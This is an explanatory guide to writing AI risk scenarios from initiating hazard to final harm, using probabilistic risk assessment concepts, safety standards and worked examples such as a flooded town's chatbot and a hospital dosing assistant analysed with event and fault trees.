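# How to build a risk scenario for AI, from initiating hazard to final harm

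## What is a risk scenario, and what must it contain?

A risk scenario describes, in causal order, how one source of danger could lead to one harm. Engineers write risk scenarios for nuclear plants, spacecraft and oil platforms, usually as the first stage of a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the accidents a system could have and estimates how likely and how damaging each would be. Researchers have since adapted the practice to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that writing a scenario is useful even before anyone estimates likelihood or severity, because it shows how different kinds of evidence, such as test results and incident reports, relate to the same harm.

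Many statements about AI risk do not have this form. "AI could spread dangerous falsehoods" is a typical one. It may well be true, but nobody could say when it had come true, how likely it is, or which safeguard would make it less likely. Here is the same worry as a scenario, with invented details:

1. Hazard and initiating event: A chatbot sometimes gives false answers in a confident tone. On the morning after a flood, a resident of a small town asks it whether the tap water is safe to drink, and the answer is yes. Two hours earlier the water company had told customers to boil their water.
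2. Preconditions: The flood has contaminated the supply. The chatbot's search index does not yet include the company's notice. Many residents ask a chatbot before they look at the company's website.
3. Intermediate events: The resident posts the answer in a neighbourhood group. Others ask the same question and get the same answer. About 300 households drink unboiled water.
4. Barriers: The developer has a filter that redirects questions about emergencies to official sources. It fails, because the question did not mention the flood. The water company's text message to customers works, but only half of the town has registered a phone number.
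5. Harm: Forty residents fall ill with a stomach infection, and two of them need hospital treatment.

People can now challenge specific parts of the scenario. The developer can test whether the filter catches the question, the water company can check how many phone numbers it holds, and a doctor may object that forty cases is far too many or far too few for 300 households.

### Hazard, harm and risk

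Risk analysts have had trouble agreeing on their vocabulary. In its early days, the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) reports that the committee worked for four years, gave up, and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. It need not be physical. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, list energy, toxic material and pathogens as examples, and also information, such as a message that causes panic. In AI, Murray and colleagues write, the hazard is often a capability, property or tendency of a model. (Authors differ on how far back in the chain the hazard lies, a dispute for the next section.)

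Harm is the damage at the end of a scenario, and some definitions of it are broader than others. Haugen and Rausand's teaching slides, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, limit harm to physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment. Aven and colleagues include psychological injury, and Murray and colleagues add economic damage and societal disruption. The difference matters for AI because a scenario might end with a false story keeping voters at home on election day. That isn't harm under Haugen and Rausand's definition, so the scenario would need a broader one, such as Murray and colleagues'.

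Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The classic account of how it differs from a hazard comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A hazard, they wrote, simply exists as a source, whereas risk includes the likelihood that the source will turn into actual loss or injury. Their example is the ocean. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk; a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one. The ocean is the same in both cases, and the ship is a safeguard. They put the idea in symbolic form:

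risk = hazard / safeguards

This formula illustrates that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero; it is not meant for calculation. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's mistakes pose little risk when people use it to draft birthday cards but considerably more when they ask it about drinking water.

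### Three questions and a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick held that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An analyst answers by making a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The curly brackets mean "the set of", and N is the number of scenarios. For the flooded town, part of the list might look like this, again with invented figures:

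| Scenario | Probability in a year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter catches the question | 1 in 20 | Nobody ill |
| Filter fails, text message reaches nearly everyone | 1 in 100 | Five ill |
| Filter fails, text message reaches half the town | 1 in 500 | Forty ill, two in hospital |

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths as equal to the certainty of one death, though the two situations are different. They preferred "probability and consequence", which keeps the full list of scenarios. Analysts can also draw this list as a risk curve, which a later section explains. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds a practical reason: a cautious decision maker gives more weight to extreme losses than to the average, and multiplying probability by consequence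 hides those extremes.

Each line on the list is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, and Kaplan and Garrick ask only that the categories do not overlap. Paté-Cornell likewise advises analysts to work with classes of scenarios, because the number of scenarios becomes unmanageable as they add detail. Scenario writers therefore have to decide how specific to be. No list will include everything that could happen, a problem discussed in a later section.

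In 1997, Kaplan advised looking for scenarios by first describing what should happen if all goes to plan, which he labelled S₀. In the flooded town, S₀ is a chatbot answer that passes on the notice to boil water. Every risk scenario departs from S₀ at some point, which Kaplan calls the initiating event, and stops in a condition he calls the end state.

In its glossary entry *Risk*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still defines risk as the combined answer to the three questions. In *Level 3 PRA Project*, the NRC adds a fourth question that modern assessments also address: how confident are the analysts in their other answers?

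### The five requirements

The triplet does not specify what counts as a scenario, and some official definitions require little. The IADC Lexicon's *Scenario (risk)* reproduces the US Department of Homeland Security's 2010 definition. That definition requires a hypothetical situation with a hazard, an affected entity and associated conditions, plus consequences "when appropriate". A description that listed a chatbot, a flooded town and some sick residents would meet it without explaining how one led to another.

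Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, set a stricter standard. They define a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm, and they ask its author to do five things:

- name the initiating hazard or threat;
- specify the preconditions;
- list the intermediate events in causal order, including human actions and the states of technical systems;
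- identify where existing barriers may succeed or fail;
- state the final harm.

They offer this as good practice drawn from older safety fields and report no experiment comparing scenarios that meet the standard with those that do not. The argument for including each item is what a scenario's author loses by leaving it out.

Without its beginning, the water scenario would describe only forty people falling ill from tap water after a flood. That can happen without any AI, and readers could not work out what the chatbot contributed or estimate how often the chain starts. Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying that frequency by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the size of the harm.

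Preconditions define where a scenario applies. If the scenario doesn't mention that the search index lags behind official notices, the developer of a chatbot with a live feed of those notices cannot tell whether the scenario applies to its product. Preconditions also affect how bad the harm is. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, defines severity as the effect of a hazard "under the conditions described in the particular scenario". Haugen and Rausand use the related term "risk-influencing factors" for fairly stable conditions that make an accident more likely or a barrier weaker, and they stress that these are not events. Authors can use this distinction to separate preconditions, which hold throughout the scenario, from the sequence of events, which happen at particular moments.

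Without the events in between, readers have to take it on trust that a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. These events should include human actions, which are easy to forget when the subject is software. The chatbot's answer makes nobody ill until residents believe it, forward it and drink the water. Causal order also matters, because the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Touzet and colleagues consider a coherent chain necessary for calculating these probabilities.

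If a scenario leaves out the barriers, readers can't see which ones to fix. The final harm will also seem more likely than it is, because a chain of events that has to get past a filter and a text message reaches its end less often than one that meets no obstacle. Haugen and Rausand give the example of a gas leak at a process plant. Gas escapes from a flange, the detectors pick it up and the alarm sounds. The shutdown system then fails to cut off the flow, and the gas ignites. The firefighting system puts out the fire in about an hour. Nobody is hurt, but the plant is seriously damaged and production stops for 20 days. Because the scenario includes the barriers, a manager can see that the shutdown system is the first thing to check.

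Published AI scenarios often stop before the final harm. Touzet and colleagues found in their review that the available examples do not usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. If a scenario stops at "the public is misled", decision makers cannot compare it with any other or judge what a safeguard is worth. Stating the harm means saying who suffers it and what unit it is measured in. Murray and colleagues, whose main application is cyberattacks, chose economic damage in US dollars.

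Short scenarios rarely meet the full standard, even in textbooks. Haugen and Rausand give no preconditions for the gas leak. They do not mention what could ignite the gas or whether anyone was working nearby, although the good outcome for the staff may depend on it. One of Touzet and colleagues' examples starts with the release of a model that can create convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into giving away access, and ends in a widespread power grid failure. It leaves out how an attacker gets from a deceived employee to the grid's controls, how many people lose power, and for how long. These gaps are forgivable in an example meant to illustrate a diagram, but a utility company could not act on the scenario as it stands.

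### Neighbouring ideas

AI developers publish a good deal of material that resembles a risk scenario but does another job.

A capability score records how well a model performs on a test. It measures the hazard, and Touzet and colleagues treat it as an input to a risk model, not its output. For example, a chatbot's error rate on factual questions does not show how many people will drink unsafe water because of a wrong answer. Murray and colleagues likewise criticize the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which in 2025 set thresholds for capabilities rather than risks.

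A threat model usually assumes an adversary who intends harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist group, but the water scenario has no adversary. Touzet and colleagues classify threat modelling as one branch of risk modelling, though they note that some sources also use the term for accidents.

A risk scenario follows one departure from the plan to one end state. It is much narrower than a foresight narrative, which describes how a whole society or industry might develop, often over years and through many causes. A foresight narrative is meant to widen the reader's sense of what is possible.

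People also confuse risk scenarios with safety cases, which argue step by step, from evidence, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. The author of a safety case gathers support for that claim, while the author of a risk scenario follows events in the order they would occur. Touzet and colleagues see the two as complementary because completed scenarios can serve as evidence in a safety case.

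### Where the method came from

The idea of a chain is older than the tools for analysing it. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for US nuclear weapons, proposed in a memorandum to treat a reactor disaster as a "chain of events" built from small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would study each link separately and combine the results. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400*, a history for the NRC, that the company realised within eight months that it could not produce realistic probabilities. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the failure data did not suit the statistical method, and the statisticians and engineers did not know enough about each other's subjects.

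Better tools came from aerospace. Around 1960, Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons. These diagrams trace an unwanted event back to its causes. NASA tried them on the Apollo programme but, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2018), believed the resulting risk estimate was too high and abandoned the numbers.

The nuclear industry then carried out the first full-scale assessment, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, led a team of more than 50 people for three years. A review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, points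 out in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen's team had already identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in the accident. The team's account of how an accident might unfold proved useful even though reviewers had criticized some of its calculations.

NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Its procedures guide drew heavily on nuclear practice and later became the starting point for a guide to offshore drilling (Youngblood, 2017, *Overview of "BSEE-2016-XXX Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications"*). Chemical companies also adopted the method.

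Researchers applied formal risk assessment to AI later than to other fields. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Barrett and Baum used fault trees to map routes to a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, but did not assign probabilities to them. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI in general that uses broad bands of likelihood instead of exact figures. Murray and colleagues went further the same year and estimated a probability for each step of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

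## Where does the chain begin, and where does it end?

An author has to decide how far back to look for a hazard before writing it down. In the flooded town, the illness traces back to contaminated water, then to a chatbot's false answer, then to an out-of-date search index and the training that made the chatbot sound certain. The scenario could start at any of these points, and published definitions support nearly all of them.

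### What different authors put first

The broadest definition is the one used so far, any "potential source of harm". It comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for standards committees that deal with safety, and covers both the contaminated water and the chatbot's false confidence. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, find it too abstract to apply directly to AI and note that particular industries narrow it. In ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, a hazard has to come from a malfunction. That fits failing brakes better than a chatbot that works as designed and is still wrong. Their own definition starts the chain further back, at the root causes that stop an AI system from doing what it should. If a self-driving car detects pedestrians with dark skin less reliably than others, the hazards would be causes such as biased training data or a poorly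 chosen performance measure.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) starts the chain with a model's capability. In one example, the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin starts with capabilities because they are dual-use and may or may not lead to harm. The biological knowledge that could help a terrorist, for example, also helps medical researchers. This starting point also matches what leading AI companies already test for. Chin admits that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective.

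Nuclear engineers start with an initiating event. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reactor companies, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (RG 1.254, 2026), defines this as a disturbance that challenges a plant's control and safety systems and could lead to a release of radioactive material if those systems fail. The event is the change in the plant's condition, whether an operator, a broken pump or an earthquake caused it. AI has similar events. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, lists a hostile user's jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour, a hallucination about something important, and a sudden jump in capabilities.

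In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident, such as an injury or a breach of human rights. The false answer about the water is therefore a hazard until somebody falls ill, when it becomes part of an incident. The definition is sensible for people who collect reports, because it lets them record near misses. It is less useful for building a chain, because it does not distinguish the event that starts the chain from the conditions that already existed.

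| Definition | What comes first | In the flooded town |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Any potential source of harm | The contaminated water, or the chatbot's false confidence |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | A root cause in how people build or run the system | Training that never taught the chatbot to admit its information might be old |
| Chin | A capability of the model | The ability to write fluent, convincing answers |
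| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | An event that demands a response | The false answer on the morning after the flood |
| OECD | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm | The false answer, or the out-of-date index |

### How the starting point changes the safeguards

A scenario can only show safeguards that act after its starting point. Suppose it starts with the chatbot's false answer. The water company's text message, a neighbour who has read the notice, or a doctor who spots the outbreak early could still help. The developer's filter does not appear, because it has already failed. If the scenario starts a minute earlier, with the resident's question, it includes the filter.

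Starting the chain with the chatbot's tendency to sound certain adds more steps the developer could take, such as testing the model on questions about emergencies before release, training it to mention the age of its information, or connecting it to a live feed of official notices. Starting with the flood adds steps the water company could take, such as protecting the treatment works. The chatbot is then one of several ways a warning can fail to reach people.

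Starting the chain earlier makes it longer and its beginning harder to count. A capability is not an event that happens a certain number of times a year, so it cannot provide the frequency that a risk calculation needs. The practical solution is to name both a hazard and an initiating event, as the flood scenario does. If the scenario is for the chatbot's developer, the initiating event should be the question rather than the answer, so that the scenario includes the filter.

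Even a well-chosen starting point can leave out safeguards that have nothing to do with the model. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) borrow a useful check from disaster research, which divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In their main example, the hazard is a volcanic eruption, the exposure is the people and buildings within reach, and the vulnerability is how badly it would harm them. Nobody can prevent an eruption, but a government can reduce exposure by refusing building permits near the crater, or reduce vulnerability by preparing shelters and evacuation plans. In the flooded town, exposure depends on how many households drink from the tap, and vulnerability on how many residents are infants or already ill. Zanotti and colleagues add that a very small hazard can still lead to disaster when exposure is high, which could apply to any chatbot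 with millions of users.

### What has to be true already

Exposure and vulnerability mostly exist before anything goes wrong. Safety standards have several names for such circumstances, and three of them are useful for writing an AI risk scenario.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "predisposing conditions" in SP 800-30, its 2012 guide to assessing risks to information systems. These are conditions in an organisation, a system or its surroundings that make harm more or less likely once a threat event has begun. For example, a data centre's location on a flood plain makes harm more likely, while a computer's lack of a network connection makes it less likely. Scenario writers tend to forget the conditions that make harm less likely. In the flooded town, harm is more likely because many residents ask a chatbot first, but less likely because half of the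 residents have registered a phone number with the water company.

ISO 14971, a risk management standard for medical devices, places a "hazardous situation" between the hazard and the harm, meaning a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A sequence of events leads to the hazardous situation, and harm may or may not follow. Analysts can therefore separate the chance that the situation arises from the chance that it then causes harm. For the flooded town, the hazardous situation is a household that has contaminated water in its glasses and doesn't know to boil it. An engineer with access to the chatbot's records could estimate how many households end up in that situation, while a doctor is better placed to estimate how many of them will fall ill.

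The third term, "triggering conditions", comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for cases in which nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a specific feature of a driving situation that sets off a dangerous reaction from the system. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a road sign for a stationary car and brake hard on a motorway. Every component works, but the designers did not allow for that sign in that position. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that the standard extends ISO 26262 and is meant to reduce the number of situations in which a vehicle cannot be relied on to behave as its designers intended. The concept fits AI models well, since a model that gives a false answer has not usually malfunctioned in a way an engineer could repair. The developer's filter in the flooded town had a weakness from its release, and a question that did not mention the flood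 exposed it.

Of these terms, only "predisposing condition" always describes a precondition. A hazardous situation is a state that the chain itself produces, and a triggering condition can be either a standing feature of the surroundings or something that happens at a particular moment. Whichever standard they follow, scenario writers can ask whether something was already true when the initiating event occurred. If it was, it is a precondition, and if it became true afterwards, it is an event, which the definition Chin uses describes as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances".

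Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. Its permission to delete files is a precondition if the agent always had it, but an event in the chain if an employee granted it that afternoon because the agent asked. The employee could have refused, so the scenario also gains a barrier.

Whether something is a precondition or an event depends on where the scenario starts. The flood contaminated the water supply overnight, hours before the resident asked the chatbot about it, so contamination is a precondition. In a scenario that began with the flood, it would be an event. Nuclear analysts make the same distinction. They define each initiating event for a stated set of initial plant conditions, because a pump failure has different consequences at full power than when the reactor is shut down for refuelling.

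Preconditions also affect the risk estimate. If only one flood in ten contaminates the supply, an author who assumes every flood does will overstate the risk tenfold, unless the frequency of the initiating event already includes that one-in-ten chance.

### Searching from a blank sheet of paper

The examples so far, a chatbot and a flood, were given, but someone assessing a new system first has to find the starting points.

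The nuclear industry once identified possible accidents by imagining them. Edward Teller, who chaired the first US reactor safety committee in the late 1940s, recalled asking each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design safety equipment against it. If the committee could then think of a worse one, it sent the planner back to work. In 1959 Clifford Beck, of the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, conceded that nobody could be sure of having examined every possible accident. Regulators then began listing accidents to analyse. They issued examples in 1966 and a full review plan, written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, in 1975.

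Lists work less well for new designs, and several companies now want to build reactors that use molten salt, gas or liquid metal. Since 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independent advisers have urged it to make applicants search without preconceptions. The agency's 2026 guide adopts the idea and recommends starting with "a blank sheet of paper". The agency gives three reasons. People who start from a list unknowingly carry over old assumptions about how a plant behaves. They also spend their time deciding which listed events apply and never ask which are missing. The list itself may also be out of date.

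In outline, the search goes like this:

1. Assemble a team of at least three people who between them understand the design, its operation and the methods of analysis.
2. Identify every source of radioactive material, the barriers around it and the functions that keep it contained.
3. Define the end states.
4. Search for initiating events, preferably with more than one technique.
5. Group similar events.
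6. Compare the result with operating experience and earlier analyses, and have someone independent review it.

For the fourth step, the agency recommends reasoning both forward and backward. Working forward, a team starts from a fault and asks "what happens if?" In a hazard and operability study, for instance, the team goes through a process part by part and uses guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to imagine how each part could depart from its design. For the flooded town, "late" would quickly lead a team to the search index. Working backward, a team starts from the damage and asks "how can it happen?" A master logic diagram puts the unwanted end state at the top and breaks it down, level by level, until it reaches initiating events at the bottom.

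Some forward techniques need care when applied to AI. Failure modes and effects analysis examines how each component could fail. The guide repeats warnings from the Electric Power Research Institute that the method suits hardware, that engineers have not agreed on what a "software failure" is, and that the method can miss accidents in which no component has failed. Triggering conditions produce accidents of this last kind.

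A thorough search turns up more events than anyone can analyse, so the team groups those that call for a similar response. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that the tap water is safe, that a flooded road is passable, and that a child can take an adult dose of a medicine. The emergency filter and an official warning should both apply to the first two answers, so these can share a group, and the team can analyse the worst case to represent the whole group. Neither safeguard applies to the answer about the medicine, so it needs its own group. To drop an event altogether, the team has to give a technical reason that allows for uncertainty about the design.

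After their own search, applicants compare their results with the lists for similar plants and justify every difference. AI developers would also do better to search for hazards themselves before consulting published collections of AI incidents and risks.

### Searching by aspect

A reactor has pipes and pumps to go through one at a time. A language model has no such parts, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a different set of things to go through, which they call aspects. There are four categories:

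- capabilities, such as planning or the use of software tools;
- domain knowledge, such as biology or cybersecurity;
- affordances, meaning the access and resources that let the system act, such as an internet connection;
- impact domains, where harm finally appears, such as people's health, public institutions or ecosystems.

Two levels further down, these categories contain about 60 aspects. An assessor takes one of them, imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holds the others fixed and asks what new harm becomes possible. More detailed versions of the assessment also consider combinations of aspects. A model that reasons well, knows a lot about computer security and has privileged access to a network could plan an attack that would not be possible with only two of those aspects.

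For each aspect, assessors consider two types of hazard. Competence hazards arise when a system succeeds at something people do not want, and incompetence hazards arise when it fails at something they do want. The false answer about the tap water comes from incompetence. The same chatbot also poses a competence hazard, because it could write a perfect imitation of a water company's notice for somebody who wanted to cause panic. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that standard tests of accuracy and robustness detect incompetence fairly well, while competence hazards are harder to foresee and likely to cause greater harm. They also warn that the two can combine, as when a system plans skilfully but does not understand the side effects of its plans.

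The strength of this search is its breadth, which its designers deliberately chose over depth. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "systematic, but potentially overwhelming". The categories may also overlap, so that nothing falls between them, whereas Kaplan and Garrick wanted scenarios that do not overlap. Adding up the probabilities of overlapping scenarios counts some accidents twice. Wisakanto and colleagues largely avoid this by reporting the highest risk level they find for each group of aspects instead of a total. They leave it to future studies to measure how much of the hazard space their method covers.

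### Searching by actor, target and vector

Murray and colleagues begin with a narrower field, cyberattacks, which they divide by attacker, target and type of attack. They take the attackers from the research organisation RAND's scale, which runs from amateur hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The targets are sectors of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, from official US and British lists. The types of attack, or vectors, come from a study of real incidents. Combining the three gives 560 possible scenarios.

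There are too many combinations to model them all in detail, so the team favours those that have been common in the past and removes implausible ones. Amateurs, for example, do not usually attack well-guarded defence targets. From the rest, the team picks scenarios in which AI should make a difference, because it improves an attacker's skills, allows many more attacks, or enables something that was not possible before. Cybersecurity experts check the choices.

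Historical frequency is a weak basis for pruning scenarios when the technology is new, so the team includes some novel ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, allows applicants to group sequences of events but tells them not to eliminate any when sorting them into categories for licensing. Grouping still accounts for every sequence, but the team's total leaves out any combination crossed off the grid. If the chosen scenarios add up to $1 billion of damage a year, the true figure for the field will be higher, and the grid can't be used to estimate how much higher.

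The grid is the easiest of these searches to repeat and check, because other people can use the same published lists. But it only covers scenarios with an attacker, so it would have missed the flooded town, where nobody meant any harm. An author can use the grid for deliberate misuse, but should search by aspect or start from the blank sheet for accidents.

### Deciding where to stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants end states defined before anyone draws a sequence of events. Each sequence must end in either a release of radioactive material or a "safe stable state", which applicants must define for their plant. A scenario writer who doesn't define end states first will tend to stop when the story feels finished.

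Safe endings are harder to define than they look. In the flooded town, the danger continues after the chatbot gives the right answer, because the wrong one is already in a neighbourhood group and people are still acting on it. A safe ending is better defined as the point when everyone who saw the false answer has also seen the correction, or when the water is clean again.

Writers often end a scenario too early, at the failure of a system. Wisakanto and colleagues treat "AI-induced critical failure of the power grid" as the last hazard before the harm. The harm is what the power cuts then do to people. Similarly, the breakdown of an emergency service is a hazard, and the harm is the deaths that the service then fails to prevent.

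The next step is to choose a unit of harm, which Murray and colleagues match to the field of risk. They use dollars for cyberattacks, which makes it easy to compare one scenario with another, or with the cost of a safeguard. Dollars are a poor measure of forty stomach infections, because most of them cost little but still made people miserable. For the flooded town, cases of illness would be the natural unit, with hospital admissions listed separately.

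Harm also has consequences. Chin separates first-order effects from the second-order effects they cause. If AI causes mass unemployment, for example, the resulting political instability is a second-order effect. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment divides results into direct, indirect and cascading. A deepfake campaign is a direct result, and a loss of public trust is an indirect one. A cascading result involves further failures, as when a circuit breaker does not work and a short circuit becomes a much larger blackout.

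Later effects can be worse than the first, so ignoring them is risky. Following them all in one scenario is no better, because each extra step brings in causes unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. A reasonable rule is to stop at the first harm the scenario's reader would act on, and to give any serious later effect its own scenario. The illness in the flooded town would end one scenario and could begin another, in which residents who no longer trust official information ignore the next warning.

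### Measuring how bad the end is

Once several scenarios have endings, decision makers will want to rank them. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a scale with six harm severity levels, which they combine with bands of likelihood. It covers several kinds of damage, and the clearest is the number of deaths:

| Level | Name | Deaths | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
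| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it) and rounding the result:

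- Level 2: 21 ≈ 20
- Level 3: 21 × 34 = 714 ≈ 700
- Level 4: 714 × 55 = 39,270 ≈ 40,000
- Level 5: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030 ≈ 3.5 million
- Level 6: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320 ≈ 500 million

The designers chose the series because its steps grow wider as the numbers rise, which they think reflects the way harm from AI can spread through society. The series has no special connection with disasters, and they chose its starting point to give levels of a practical size. The wide steps make the scale quick to use but insensitive near the top. For example, a safeguard that cut the deaths in a scenario from 3 million to 50,000 would leave the scenario at level 4.

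The scale also contains value judgements. At the three lowest levels, one death counts the same as $10 million of damage, or as roughly 300 people out of work for a year or more. Assessors who use the scale accept these equivalences, knowingly or not. Two entries at higher levels, $40 billion at level 4 and 15,000 jobs at level 5, break the progression and look like misprints, so the death figures are safer to use.

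The flooded town does not reach level 1, since nobody dies and an outbreak of that size is unlikely to cost $10 million. A water company or the developer of a local chatbot would need a finer scale, perhaps with steps at one, ten and a hundred cases of illness.

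## How are the events in between worked out?

Once an author has chosen a beginning and an end, they still have to work out how one leads to the other. Engineers mostly do this with event trees, fault trees and a newer method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The invented accident below is small enough to try all three on.

A children's hospital uses an AI assistant to suggest drug doses. The assistant reads a child's weight from the electronic record and suggests a dose of a strong painkiller, which a doctor approves or changes. Pharmacy software compares the order with the safe range for the recorded weight and alerts the pharmacist if the dose is too high. A nurse then gives the drug and watches the child's breathing, which an overdose would slow. One evening the assistant suggests more than twice the safe dose.

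### Working forward with an event tree

An event tree starts from the initiating event, here the excessive suggestion, and branches at each point where something may or may not happen. These points follow the order in which they would occur, and each is written as a yes-or-no question. Does the doctor correct the dose? Does the pharmacy stop the order? Do the nurses notice the slow breathing in time?

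Three questions with two answers each could produce eight paths. Most event trees have fewer than the maximum, because some answers make the later questions pointless. If the doctor corrects the dose, the pharmacy has no overdose to stop. Four paths remain:

| Path | Doctor corrects the dose? | Pharmacy stops the order? | Nurses notice in time? | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | – | – | The child gets the right dose |
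| 2 | No | Yes | – | The child waits an extra hour for pain relief |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | The child needs an antidote and a night in intensive care |
| 4 | No | No | No | The child suffers brain damage or dies |

Each path is a separate risk scenario, so one initiating event has produced a set of them. Path 2 would be easy to overlook without the tree because the safeguard worked, even though a child still spent an hour in pain.

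Each question applies only to the cases that reach it. The pharmacist sees orders that a doctor has already approved, and may check them less carefully because of that. A general estimate of how often pharmacists spot overdoses could therefore be too high for this branch.

Boyer works through a larger tree in slides for NASA. Hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel, leaks inside a spacecraft. The crew or its instruments may miss the leak, detect it but fail to isolate it, or detect and isolate it. In each case the fuel can damage the flight electronics, damage only the scientific equipment, or do no serious damage. Three of the tree's nine end states are the loss of the spacecraft. Damage to the flight electronics is a possibility on several branches, but Boyer points out that the conditions differ each time. For example, more fuel escapes from a leak that nobody has isolated.

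Yes-or-no branches are crude. A doctor might reduce the dose but not by enough, and the author has to count that as a "no" or add another branch. An event tree also shows that the pharmacy can fail, but not why.

### Working backward with a fault tree

The scenario's author works out the events in between with a fault tree. The author writes the unwanted outcome at the top, in this case "the child receives an overdose", and looks for what must have happened immediately before it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) call this the "immediate cause" in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. Authors who jump straight to a distant cause, such as poor training, miss the points where somebody could have stepped in.

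Logic gates join each event to its causes. Under an AND gate, all the causes have to occur; under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The tree for the overdose looks like this, with letters for the events at the bottom:

- The child receives an overdose. This needs all of the following (AND):
  - The assistant suggests an overdose. Either cause is enough (OR):
    - **W**: the record shows the wrong weight
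    - **M**: the assistant misreads the dosing guideline
  - **D**: the doctor approves the dose without correcting it
  - The pharmacy does not stop the order. Any of these is enough (OR):
    - **W**: the record shows the wrong weight, so no alert appears
    - **F**: the alert software is out of service
    - **I**: the pharmacist ignores the alert

Event W is realistic. *Weighty Mistake*, a case report on the US patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, describes a girl who weighed 25 pounds (11.3 kg). A nurse entered her weight as 25 kg, and the girl received four excessive doses before her mother, a medical student, spotted the error on the discharge papers. The girl had only mild diarrhoea.

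Event D has causes of its own, which the tree leaves out for now. Engineers call this an undeveloped event.

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of bottom events that are enough to cause the overdose. Writing + for OR and · for AND, the tree becomes:

T = (W + M) · D · (W + F + I)

Multiplying out the brackets gives six combinations:

T = D · (W·W + W·F + W·I + M·W + M·F + M·I)

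Two rules of logic shorten the list. "W and W" is the same as W. And if W is enough by itself (together with D), any longer combination that includes W adds nothing. The result is:

T = W·D + M·D·F + M·D·I

The overdose can therefore happen in three ways, and in all of them the doctor approves the dose. In the first, the weight is wrong. In the other two, the assistant misreads the guideline, and either the alert software is down or the pharmacist ignores the alert.

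When the recorded weight is wrong, only the doctor protects the child, although the pharmacy is meant to as well. The pharmacy software compares the dose with the same wrong weight, so it can't catch the error. The hospital would learn this from the tree before any child was hurt, without having to estimate any probabilities.

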